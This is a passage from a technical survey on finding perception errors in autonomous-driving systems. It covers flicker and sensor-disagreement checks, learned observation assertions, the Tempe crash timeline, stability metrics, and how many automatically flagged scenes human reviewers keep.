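The cut-off is 0.1 when λ = 9 and 0.01 when λ = 99. Decision trees trained on 21,831 labelled BDD100K images estimate p from 68 features, such as the box's size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes and the scores of competing classes. Unlike a calibration curve, this estimate can rank a faint pedestrian above a brighter reflection, which is needed given the night-time results. Part of the evaluation has not been done yet, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the method avoids.

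False alarms do less harm in a fleet's logs than in a moving car, because low-scoring candidates in a log never reach the planner and a slower program at the depot can sort them. Still, at 43 false alarms per frame, a two-hour drive of 72,000 frames contains about 3.1 million. Storing all 1,000 candidates per frame, each with six four-byte numbers, takes about 1.7 gigabytes per camera, roughly half the size of the compressed video at BDD100K's rate.

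Someone must also decide which of the extra boxes deserve a label. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) questions whether a detector can sensibly report every object in an image, known or not, because it is unclear what counts as an object, and gives a car's tyres as an example. An operator wants to review a tyre lying on the motorway but not the tyres on a parked car, although the boxes may look much the same.

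For some objects, the detector produces no candidate box, however low the score threshold. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues allow for limits on missed objects that no threshold can meet, even though they kept every box that scored above 0.001. The detector's output on the frame doesn't show these misses, so a search for them has to use other frames, another sensor or another network.

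## Can flicker and disagreement between sensors reveal errors that confidence hides?

An object that a detector misses in one frame often has a box in the frames before and after, and a separate lidar detector may also have found it. Comparing these outputs does not require the confidence score, so it can reveal errors where the detector gave a high score or no output. In the classification used by Ferreira and colleagues, such a comparison is an external monitor, which works independently of the network it checks, so an operator can also apply it to a supplier's closed system.

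### Linking boxes over time

A flicker check relies on a tracker to match boxes that show the same object in different frames, usually by how much the boxes overlap. The check then looks for objects that disappear and reappear within a time T that engineers choose.

```
tracks = link boxes in neighbouring frames by overlap, ignoring class

for each track:
    for each gap between two of its boxes:
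        if the gap lasts less than T:
            flag "flicker"
    if the whole track lasts less than T:
        flag "brief appearance"
    if the class changes more than once within T:
        flag "unstable class"
```

Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second and T is one second. The detector draws a box around a car in frames 1 to 20 and again from frame 24 onwards. A real car can't leave the road and come back within three frames, so the check flags the gap. If the car is missing for three seconds, it may have driven behind a building, and the check ignores the gap because it is longer than T.

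Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned this idea into a general tool. A developer supplies a rule for identifying the same object, a list of properties that should stay the same, and a time window of T seconds. By default, an object may appear or disappear once within that window, but appearing, vanishing and reappearing is a violation. The name "model assertion" comes from the assertions that programmers put into code to test whether a value makes sense.

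The flicker check needs frames that are close together. Kang and colleagues did not run it on nuScenes because two frames per second was too sparse. A car crossing the road at 10 metres per second moves five metres between those frames, more than its own length, so its boxes no longer overlap and the tracker may not link them. The team tested the check on night video from a fixed street camera instead.

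### Projecting lidar boxes into the image

A lidar detector returns boxes in three dimensions, and an ordinary camera detector returns rectangles in the image. To compare them, software projects each corner of the lidar box into the image. A corner X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres ahead lands

u = f · X / Z

pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a corner 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead lands 100 pixels from the centre. The vertical position follows the same formula.

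```
failures = 0
for each lidar box:
    project its eight corners into the image
    draw the smallest rectangle around the projected corners
    if the rectangle lies inside the image
       and overlaps no camera box:
        failures = failures + 1
return failures
```

The sample code by Kang and colleagues counts only lidar boxes without a camera match, so finding objects that only the camera detected requires a second loop over the camera boxes. The code also accepts any overlap as a match, which hides some errors. If the camera detector misses a child standing in front of a van, the child's projected lidar box still overlaps the van's camera box and counts as matched. Requiring a minimum overlap and using each camera box only once would catch this.

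### How often the flags were right

For each check, Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged examples by hand. They ran the sensor check on nuScenes with a lidar detector and an image detector called SSD. They ran the flicker and brief-appearance checks on the street video with SSD alone.

| Check | What triggers it | Flags with a model error | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 48 of 50 | 96% |
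| Brief appearance | An object is present only for a moment | 44 of 50 | 88% |
| Overlapping boxes | Three vehicle boxes overlap strongly | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Sensor disagreement | Lidar and camera boxes do not match | 49 of 50 | 98% |

The other eight flicker and brief-appearance flags came from errors in linking boxes across frames. Each check took at most 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. With only 50 flags per check, the figures are uncertain by several points, and an interval around the 88%, for example, runs from about 76% to 94%. The study measured precision but not how many errors the checks missed.

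Some of the errors had high confidence scores. For each check on the street video, Kang and colleagues took the ten errors with the highest confidence and compared them with all the boxes in the video. The errors reached the 94th percentile, so a search that starts with the least confident boxes would reach them almost last. (A box missing because of flicker has no confidence of its own, so for that check they averaged the scores of the boxes around the gap.)

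SSD was a weak detector for both tasks. It had been trained on everyday photographs, and its mean average precision was 34.4% on the street video and 10.6% on nuScenes. When a camera detector misses that many vehicles, a lidar box with no match is very likely to be a camera error. The 98% may be hard to repeat with a better detector, because disagreements would be rarer and a larger share of them might come from timing or projection errors.

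### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

The flags can also determine which frames people label. Kang and colleagues developed a selection algorithm, BAL, that works in rounds.

1. In the first round, it samples at random from the frames that each check has flagged.
2. After retraining the detector, it measures how much each check's number of flags has fallen.
3. It spends most of the next round's budget on the checks whose flags fell most, and favours frames with more severe violations. It spreads 25% of the budget evenly over all checks.
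4. If no check's flags fell by at least 1%, it returns to random selection or selection by low confidence.

On the street video, with 100 frames labelled per round for five rounds, the detector reached a mean average precision of 62% with 40% fewer labels than either random or low-confidence selection needed. By the fifth round it was 1.5 percentage points ahead of both. BAL also beat both alternatives on nuScenes. The 40% is the largest saving in the study and comes from a single fixed camera, with two runs per method, so a moving fleet may see less. (A later section compares other selection rules on driving data.)

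BAL treats fewer flags as a sign of a better detector, but a detector can also stop flickering by missing a car in every frame. An operator who uses BAL needs a labelled test set to tell improvement from consistent misses.

Software can use the same checks to propose labels without a human annotator. When a car's detection flickers out, the software can add a box at the car's average position in neighbouring frames, and when the camera detector misses a vehicle, it can project the lidar box into the image. Training on such labels raised SSD's mean average precision from 34.4% to 49.9% on the street video and from 10.6% to 14.1% on nuScenes. Both gains are large relative to low starting scores.

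### Missed cars that a tracker or a second camera reveals

In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) searched specifically for missed objects, using only camera images. Their first cue comes from a tracker that follows an image patch from frame to frame. If the tracker still follows a car where the detector no longer returns a box, the car is a candidate miss.

The other cue compares the two images of a stereo camera. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the offset in pixels is

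d = f · B / Z

where B is the distance between the two lenses. With f = 1,000 and lenses half a metre apart, a car 25 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. The software moves each detection from the right image by the offset it measures there. If the detector has no box in that place in the left image, the car is again a candidate miss.

Many candidates are wrong because trackers drift or because a car can be visible to one lens and hidden from the other. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to pick out the real misses. It uses features such as the candidate's size, position and overlap with other boxes. They trained the detectors, the tracker and the classifier only on scenes from a video game, then tested them on real driving from KITTI. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

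| Detector | Tracker: all candidates | Tracker: with classifier | Stereo: all candidates | Stereo: with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors, and its raw candidates were also the most reliable. This makes it less of a concern that precision falls as detectors improve. A poor detector reports nonexistent cars that appear and disappear, and each one can create a false candidate.

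With RRC on KITTI, the tracker cue predicted 1,335 errors and the stereo cue 1,509, but only 493 were in both sets, so using both cues reveals many more misses than using one. However, the average precision covers only the candidates. A car that the detector misses in every frame and both images produces no candidate, so it doesn't lower the score.

Ramanagopal and colleagues also plotted the predicted errors on a map of Oxford. Several intersections had about twice as many predicted errors per frame as others that looked similar. An operator could use such a map to decide where to send test vehicles, even if some predictions are wrong.

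### Errors that never flicker

If a detector misses the same parked trailer in all 50 frames, a flicker check finds nothing, because there is no track to have a gap. A reflection that looks like a parked car in every frame also passes the check. The causes of confident errors described earlier, such as a class missing from the training data or a consistent labelling mistake, tend to produce steady errors like these. A flicker check works best on objects the detector can barely find, where small changes in the image move the score above or below the threshold.

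Kang and colleagues also checked human labels by looking for objects whose label changed between frames. They bought labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video, and 32 of the 469 boxes had the wrong class. The check caught four of these errors. It probably missed so many because a labeller who mistakes a truck for a car will do so whenever that truck appears, and because few vehicles can have appeared in more than one of the random frames.

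Some steady errors still look implausible. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, describe a system called Fixy that learns from existing labels what is normal. For each class it estimates how common each box volume and each speed is. A track's score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, so a truck with volume probabilities of 0.37 and 0.39 in two frames and a speed probability of 0.21 scores

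(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

To find wrong detections, Fixy replaces each probability p with 1 − p, so that unlikely tracks rank highest. The truck then scores −0.40. A phantom with probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02 scores −0.04 and ranks above the truck in the review queue.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on five scenes from the Lyft Level 5 driving dataset, after removing every error that the older flicker, brief-appearance and overlapping-box checks had found. Of Fixy's ten highest-ranked remaining candidates, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for uncertainty sampling, which picks predictions near a confidence threshold. Fixy found errors with confidence as high as 95%. Many were in tracks with no missing frames, where the boxes overlapped from frame to frame but their size or movement was unlikely. The test was small and did not measure how many errors Fixy missed.

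Fixy can also search for objects that labellers missed, by looking for plausible tracks from a lidar detector that have no human label. In one 15-second scene that Kang and colleagues had audited completely, its top ten candidates per class included 18 of the 24 missed objects. The team found missing labels in 32 of the 46 Lyft validation scenes, so if a check were scored against unaudited labels, some of its correct flags would be counted as false alarms.

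### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first detected her, and it reported no sensor failure during the trip.

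| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
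| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the pedestrian until the crash, but the software never classified her as one. Each time her assigned class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. It treated unknown objects as stationary because they had no assumed goal, and it assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software never had a long enough history under one class to predict this.

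The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and a one-second delay began. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The human operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down until about a second before impact.

The check in the first pseudocode would have found no flicker here, because the woman never vanished from the sensor data. Its class-change test, with T set to one second, would have fired during the switching that began 3.8 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, the car was about 74 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second, so steady braking of about 2.7 m/s² could have stopped it. But a class change alone would be a poor reason to brake, because a distant object can change class often without being a threat. The same signal could instead flag drives for later review, and reviewing an earlier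 drive with a similar pattern might have exposed the loss of tracking history.

The pseudocode links boxes by overlap alone so that the links don't depend on the class labels being checked. If the tracker starts a new track whenever the class changes, an object whose class flickers will appear in its tracks as several short-lived objects, each with a constant class.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a software version from September 2018. According to Uber, this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The version also included other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the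 effect of keeping earlier positions.

### Trackers that smooth the signal away

*Albireo* (2026), a paper on video object detection on small devices rather than driving, gives a typical rule for bridging short gaps in tracking. If an established object has no box in the current frame, the software keeps its track, provided the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5 and the software has not already done so in two consecutive frames. Without the rule, the object could disappear for longer than the detector missed it, because a new track needs several detections before the software reports it.

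A flicker check on the output of such a tracker misses every gap of one or two frames. An operator who wants to learn about the detector should therefore run the check on the raw boxes, or have the tracker record each gap it fills. A check on the finished tracks is still useful for finding gaps that reach the planner.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, warn that a well-built tracker hides instability in the detector. A box can be unstable without vanishing, and a check that looks only for gaps would miss this. In one of their examples, the box around a stationary vehicle shook, and the software predicted that the vehicle was about to merge into traffic.

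Their Stability Index compares an object's predictions in two consecutive frames:

SI = SI_c · (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h) / 3

The four terms measure how steady the confidence, position, size and heading are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the confidence term is 0.5 and the other three are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the index is 0.43. The calculation uses labelled boxes to subtract the object's true movement, so it suits a test set better than unlabelled fleet recordings.

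On the Waymo dataset, Wang and colleagues found no evident correlation between the index and mean average precision. A detector update that finds more objects could therefore raise or lower the number of flicker flags, so an operator can't treat that number as an error rate.

One training method adds a penalty for differences between a detector's errors on the same object in neighbouring frames. It raised the stability index of a detector called CenterPoint from 80.52 to 86.00 for vehicles. The extra penalty is zero when the two errors are equal, even if both are large. This training probably helps the tracker and planner, but it might also turn some flickering errors into steady ones that a flicker check can't find.

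### Gaps and mismatches with innocent causes

When a cyclist passes behind a parked van and disappears for half a second, the track has a gap shorter than T. This causes a false alarm, since the detector made no error. Software can reduce these false alarms by estimating where the cyclist should be during the gap and checking whether a nearer object covers that place. Ramanagopal and colleagues list heavy occlusion and crowds with crossing paths among the remaining difficulties, because the tracker fails there.

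Camera motion can also look like flicker in checks on individual pixels, because it shifts the whole image. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures how often a pixel's class changes between frames of drone video. For one network, the average over five scenes was 30.25% when pixels were compared at the same image coordinates, and 26.24% when points in the scene were matched using depth and camera position. Camera motion therefore explained some of the apparent flicker, but most of it remained.

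Sensor comparisons also depend on timing and alignment. Suppose a car is turning at 20 degrees per second and its lidar and camera frames are 50 milliseconds apart. The view rotates by one degree in that time, which shifts the projected lidar boxes by about 17 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 40 metres away is only 15 pixels wide in the image, so the lidar box misses the camera box completely. A vehicle's boxes would still overlap at that distance because it is wider. These false disagreements will mostly affect small, distant objects during turns.

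*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists late or unsynchronised timestamps and misaligned sensors among the faults that affect perception, and describes how unsynchronised frames can combine with delayed radar echoes or blended camera frames to duplicate a target. Disagreements between sensors that come from these faults reveal a real problem, but fixing it takes calibration or repair, not more labelled images. If a car suddenly produces many more disagreements than the rest of the fleet, it is worth checking its sensors before labelling its clips.

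A roof-mounted lidar and a camera behind the windscreen have different viewpoints, so a van can hide a pedestrian from one but not the other. A mismatch between their detectors then does not prove that either made an error, because both may be right about what their sensors recorded.

### Two sensors that miss the same object

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide the broadest recent measurement of how camera and lidar errors overlap. They ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes validation scenes and recorded which found each of the 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, and all values are percentages.

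| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera misses that lidar found | Lidar misses that camera found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 42 | 22 |
| 0–10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 72 | 67 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 54 | 36 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 43 | 18 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 24 | 6 |

Within 10 metres, comparing the camera and lidar detectors' outputs would reveal about seven in ten of each detector's misses. Beyond 50 metres, the lidar found only a quarter of the objects that the camera missed. Across all distances, both detectors missed 46.0% of bicycles, compared with 23.0% of cars.

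The two detectors also miss the same objects more often than they would by chance. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both would miss 21% of the objects, but both missed 31.2%. The gap persists within each distance band, so distance alone does not explain it. Small or half-hidden objects are harder for both sensors to detect. Shared training labels could add to the problem, as they do in an ensemble.

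These percentages depend on the matching rule. Cao and colleagues required the predicted and labelled boxes to overlap by 0.3 when seen from above, with a confidence threshold of 0.3. If a camera detector places a pedestrian 0.7 metres across just 40 centimetres too far away, the overlap falls to 0.27 and the pedestrian counts as missed. Cameras don't measure distance directly, so the camera detector probably found some of the "lidar only" objects but misplaced them. A check that projects boxes into the image would count many of these as agreement, since errors in distance barely move a box in the image.

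Disagreement is also too common to use as a flag by itself. The validation set has about 31 labelled objects per frame, and on average there were nearly ten that only one detector matched. A trigger that fires on any disagreement would flag almost every frame, whether or not the error mattered for driving. To stay within an upload quota, the software has to rank the disagreements, for example by how long they last.

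### Which sensor is wrong

A lidar box without a camera match may mean that the camera detector missed a real object or that the lidar detector reported one that wasn't there. The check counts both errors the same way. A third source, such as a radar detection or a frame from a second later, when the object is closer, can settle some of these cases. In recorded drives, a person can also review the scene to see which detector was wrong.

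Cao and colleagues found that 16.8% of traffic cones but just 2.9% of trucks were detected only by the camera, while 24.2% of trucks were detected only by lidar. So if a truck has a lidar box and no camera box, a camera miss is plausible. But these figures cover only real objects, so they do not measure how often each detector reports an object that isn't there.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests, as an optional extension, using a small model to predict the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement, then comparing each sensor's data with that prediction. If the camera's data deviate strongly and the radar's do not, the camera is probably at fault. This method would have trouble with a sudden real change, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, because data from the sensor that detects the pedestrian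 first would also deviate more from the prediction.

### When one network combines the sensors

Many recent detectors merge camera and lidar features inside a single network before producing any boxes, so there are no separate camera and lidar boxes to compare. Cao and colleagues point out that the network's learned weights determine how much it relies on each sensor, and that nobody can inspect this in advance.

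An operator can restore the comparison by running a camera-only and a lidar-only detector beside the fused network, if the computer has time to run them. This is easier at the depot. Disagreement between the two extra detectors is only an indirect sign of trouble, because the fused network may have resolved it correctly. A more direct check is to look for objects that both extra detectors found but the fused network did not report.

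A flicker check still works on a fused network's boxes. To catch objects that the network misses consistently, a monitor can use the network's internal activations. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for lidar detectors that tracks five statistics of each channel's activations over successive frames to detect missed objects. On nuScenes, it separated failures from normal operation better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time. It needs access to the detector's internals but no changes to the detector.

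Some newer driving systems output a planned path and a written explanation of it, without object boxes. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether the two agree, for instance whether a model that states it will slow for a pedestrian actually plans to slow. People labelled 100 planned paths. Seven of the nine unsafe paths contradicted the stated reasoning, but so did 19 of the 91 safe ones, so a contradiction identified an unsafe path with only 27% precision. The other two unsafe paths matched their explanations, so a model that misjudges the scene can still describe its plan accurately. An automatic monitor matched the human judgements of consistency best, with an F1 score of 0.82, when it received the path described relative to the lanes.

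## How many flagged scenes turn out to be harmless?

Even an accurate signal can flag almost only harmless scenes, because hazardous perception errors are rare. In a hypothetical example, a fleet records one million scenes, and perception makes a hazardous error in 10 of them. If a signal flags 95% of the hazardous scenes and 5% of the others, it raises about 50,000 flags. On average, 9.5 of those flags would be for hazardous scenes, or about one in 5,300.

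The share of flags that matter is

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

where r is the recall, π the share of scenes with a hazardous error and f the false-positive rate. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.019% to 0.020%. The false-positive rate has a much larger effect, as the table shows for the same million scenes. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each flag.

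| False-positive rate | Harmless flags | Share of flags that matter | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.019% | 278 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.095% | 56 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.94% | 5.6 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% | 37 minutes |
| 1 in 105,000 | 9.5 | 50% | 6 minutes |

In principle, a chain of signals could reach the last row. If each of four signals passed 95% of the hazardous scenes and 5% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes were independent, about eight hazardous scenes and six harmless ones would pass all four. But real signals share many of their mistakes. A snowstorm can raise the novelty score, lower the confidence and make detections flicker at once, so a harmless scene that passes one signal is more likely to pass the next.

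Whether 0.019% is tolerable depends on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 cars each drive two hours a day, they record 360,000 scenes of 20 seconds daily. The signal in the first row would flag 18,000 of them, or 100 hours of video, enough to occupy about a dozen full-time reviewers. The reviewers could find three or four hazardous errors a day, but they would probably miss some because they would watch thousands of harmless clips for each important one.

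### What reviewers kept in published searches

Few operators publish the share of their automatically flagged scenes that human reviewers keep. The available figures come mostly from research groups building datasets, and each group searched for something different.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for rare situations in 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs. The software applied rules to automatically generated labels for objects, maps and movements, and used the language model Gemini to look for particular unusual objects. The targets included cyclists losing control, animals on the road, and pedestrians crossing in poor visibility. The search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and reviewers kept 30% of them. The other 4,800 or so were false alarms, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.075%, far below the 5% in the first example.

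Xu and colleagues treat the remaining 0.03% as the frequency of such situations in daily driving. That figure is better treated as a minimum, because in their case study they don't report checking the 99.9% of miles that the software left out.

The yield was much lower for *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the set of unusual road objects described earlier. An automatic search over the million scenes of the ONCE driving dataset left about 10% for people to examine. The reviewers accepted an object only if it was novel and blocked, or was about to block, a possible path of the vehicle. They kept 1,057 scenes, about 1% of the candidates. The group added 8,711 more scenes during the paper's review, so the true yield may be higher. If all of those came from the same candidates, the yield would be nearly 10%.

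The highest yield for rare situations comes from *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of California, Los Angeles, and the automated-vehicle company Motional. The team had Gemini rate the difficulty of 30-second clips, more than 100,000 in total, on a scale from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed only the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them.

Several things made this figure high. Engineers had already filtered the logs, although normal driving still made up 44.3% of the scenario types in the candidate pool. The experts checked ratings that the model had already assigned, which may have encouraged them to agree. The threshold was also fairly low. Of the clips in the final dataset, 81.3% had a rating of 5 or 6, which requires that the car had to adjust its behaviour but not that a conflict was imminent. Counting only the 18.7% rated 7 or higher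 would reduce the yield to about 15%.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, looked for bad human driving. They scored recorded driving with fixed rules, such as those for lane keeping, safety distance, progress and comfort, and picked out low-scoring segments. Annotators then judged whether the driver had behaved reasonably in the circumstances. Only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second windows were real failures. The rest included sensible manoeuvres, such as crossing a lane line to get around an obstacle.

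Even a simple event can be hard to detect automatically. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for identifying driving styles, includes a human check of six kinds of automatically detected manoeuvre. For five kinds, 94.8% to 99.6% of a sample of 1,000 detections were correct. For the sixth, lane changes, annotators reviewed all 36,488 candidates that they could watch on video, and 61.2% were real lane changes.

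| Source | What reviewers had to confirm | Candidates | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A novel object in or near the vehicle's path | About 100,000 scenes | About 1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Unreasonable driving by a person | 33,577 windows of two seconds | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | A rare, challenging situation | 6,888 miles | 30% |
| *DriveDNA* | A lane change | 36,488 events | 61.2% |
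| Huang and colleagues | An unusual event that changed the car's behaviour | Clips rated 5 or higher | 81.7% |

The yields depend as much on the question reviewers were asked as on the software. Deciding whether a car changed lanes is easier than deciding whether an object is both novel and in the way. None of the five studies checked whether perception had made an error. A kangaroo on the road counts as a rare situation even if the detector found it at once, so the share of these candidates that reveal a hazardous perception error must be smaller than the yields, possibly much smaller. No one seems to have published a review yield for a fleet that selects scenes by softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement or a novelty score.

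Le and colleagues, who scored six-second windows of driving for unusualness, report that 84 of their 100 highest-scoring windows matched hand-written rules for abnormal driving. A simpler version of the method found 65 matches, and a random sample contained 12. No one confirmed that the 84 were dangerous or that the other 16 were harmless, so these figures don't show what share of flagged windows were harmless. The 12 matches in the random sample are also puzzling, because the rules marked only about 2% of the dataset, which would predict about two matches per hundred windows.

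### What the harmless flags contain

Many harmless flags are for strange objects that are out of the car's way. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) placed 11 kinds of object that their detector had never seen, such as barrels, hay bales and mailboxes, into scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. Of 17,311 appearances of these objects, 1,043 (6%) were in a zone ahead of the car where they could cause harm. The proportion on real roads will differ, but most strange objects beside a road stay there.

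Some strange objects are harmless even when they are in the lane. The dashcam videos that AlShami and colleagues describe include plastic bags and smoke on the road. A car can drive through either, but if it brakes hard for a plastic bag, it may be hit from behind.

Unusual weather produces many harmless flags. Perception often works in conditions that the training data lack, as the experiments with brightened images showed. If snow raises the novelty score above the threshold, every car in the region flags its whole drive, and after the first hundred clips a reviewer learns little from more of them. Grouping the flags by weather and place before review would remove most of the repetition.

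A missed object may also be too far away or too well hidden to matter yet. If a detector first finds a pedestrian at 60 metres and the car needs 30 metres to stop, a miss at 80 metres has no effect. Software can check whether a miss mattered by following the object through later frames of a stored recording.

Other flags come from faulty measurements and are harmless to the drive. The lane-change errors in *DriveDNA* were concentrated on several Ford models, whose lane-line tracking made the cars appear to drift sideways. Counting rejected flags by vehicle model would have quickly exposed the problem. In CODA, Li and colleagues found that boxes projected from lidar into the camera image were often inaccurate.

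When software compares perception with reference labels, errors in the labels cause false flags. If an automatic labelling system marks a signpost as a pedestrian, the software flags a miss even though the detector was right to report no pedestrian. Automatic labels can be wrong quite often. Before correction, reviewers for Huang and colleagues agreed with 84.69% of the automatic explanations of the car's decisions and 76.11% of the automatic assessments of alternative actions. These are harder to label than a box around a car, so automatic labels for detection are probably wrong less often.

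Finally, a flag may record ordinary driving. A driver may take over from the assistance system simply to make a turn, though operators sometimes treat takeovers as a sign that the system was failing. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), reviewers classed 6,329 takeover clips as continued lane keeping or following with no visible manoeuvre, and another 4,192 as involving turning, for example at an intersection.

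### Filtering by distance and path

Software can remove harmless flags by estimating whether the flagged object matters to the vehicle. The pipeline behind CODA does this with simple geometry and two networks.

1. It removes the lidar points that lie on the ground and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. It draws a box around each object in the camera image and drops objects that are very small or far away.
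3. A segmentation network marks the background, such as buildings, vegetation, pavement and sky. The pipeline drops boxes that lie mostly on it.
4. An ordinary detector finds familiar objects such as cars and pedestrians. The pipeline drops boxes that overlap them.

Li and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the 1,057 scenes that people had confirmed. The table shows how many scenes still had at least one box.

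| Setting | Strict | Normal | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | 935 (25 m) | 1,040 (50 m) | 1,040 (100 m) |
| Largest permitted share of the box on background | 614 (30%) | 1,040 (45%) | 1,055 (60%) |
| Largest permitted overlap with a familiar object | 643 (none) | 1,040 (25%) | 1,041 (50%) |

Halving the maximum distance removed about 10% of the scenes that people had already judged to be risky and novel. Tightening the background limit from 45% to 30% removed about 41% of them. The experiment doesn't show how many harmless scenes the strict settings would also have removed, so we can't tell whether the losses are worthwhile.

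The real losses are probably larger, because the 1,057 scenes come from the pipeline's own proposals. On unusual KITTI objects that people had selected without the pipeline, it found 63.9% of the large objects and 39.6% of the medium-sized ones, even with a lenient overlap requirement of 0.3. Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, found 28.8% and 26.4%.

The pipeline's steps may discard some real hazards. A fallen tree across the lane may be removed as background because it counts as vegetation, and a flat sheet of metal may be removed with the ground points. The step that removes familiar objects is the most troubling for an operator looking for perception errors. If the detector confidently labels a stray horse as a cyclist, its box overlaps the proposal, and the pipeline discards the horse as a familiar object. Li and colleagues point out an advantage of the same step, which is that it keeps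 ordinary cars and pedestrians that the detector missed.

Taha and colleagues take the vehicle's motion into account. They draw a danger zone about one lane wide in front of the car, turn it with the steering angle, and set its length to

length = 2v + d

where v is the speed in metres per second and d a fixed minimum distance. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The same object can therefore be harmful at 6.6 metres per second and harmless at 1.4, even when the car is closer to it at the lower speed.

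They then trained a detector that receives the camera image, the lidar points, the speed and the steering angle, and outputs boxes labelled only "harmful" or "harmless". Its average precision on unfamiliar objects was about 0.71 for harmful ones and 0.73 for harmless ones when false boxes on empty background were left out, and 0.65 and 0.35 when they were included. Most of the false boxes were therefore labelled "harmless", which is a better error in a review queue than labelling empty background "harmful".

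The zone has obvious gaps. Its length grows in proportion to speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop, and the zone is at least 28 metres long. At 36 metres per second (130 km/h), the car needs 93 metres, but the zone covers only 72 metres plus the minimum distance. On a wet road, the zone falls short at much lower speeds. The formula also ignores what the object is and how it moves, so it treats a shopping bag like a concrete block and counts a child running towards the lane as harmless until he reaches it.

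Taha and colleagues present the zone as a proof of concept. A fleet could use a longer zone or predict where objects will go, but either change would flag more harmless scenes.

### Filtering by the effect on driving

Another kind of filter uses the vehicle's response rather than the object's position. Huang and colleagues rate a clip as valuable only if an unusual object or condition clearly changes the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes. An odd vehicle that the car passes without reacting gets a low rating. This removes most unusual roadside objects and much of the weather that perception handles well.

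The rule is seriously flawed as a filter for perception errors. If perception misses a pedestrian at the kerb and the car drives past without slowing, the rule would mark the clip as unimportant, even though the error is the reason the car didn't react. The rule works better on recordings of human driving, because the driver reacts to things the software may have missed. Even then, it cannot detect a pedestrian whom both the driver and the software overlooked.

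An operator can test the effect of an error more directly by running the planner on the recording twice, once with the objects the perception system detected and once with the corrected objects. Software then compares the two planned paths. The criterion of Oboril and colleagues for safety-relevant errors, described earlier, is based on the same idea.

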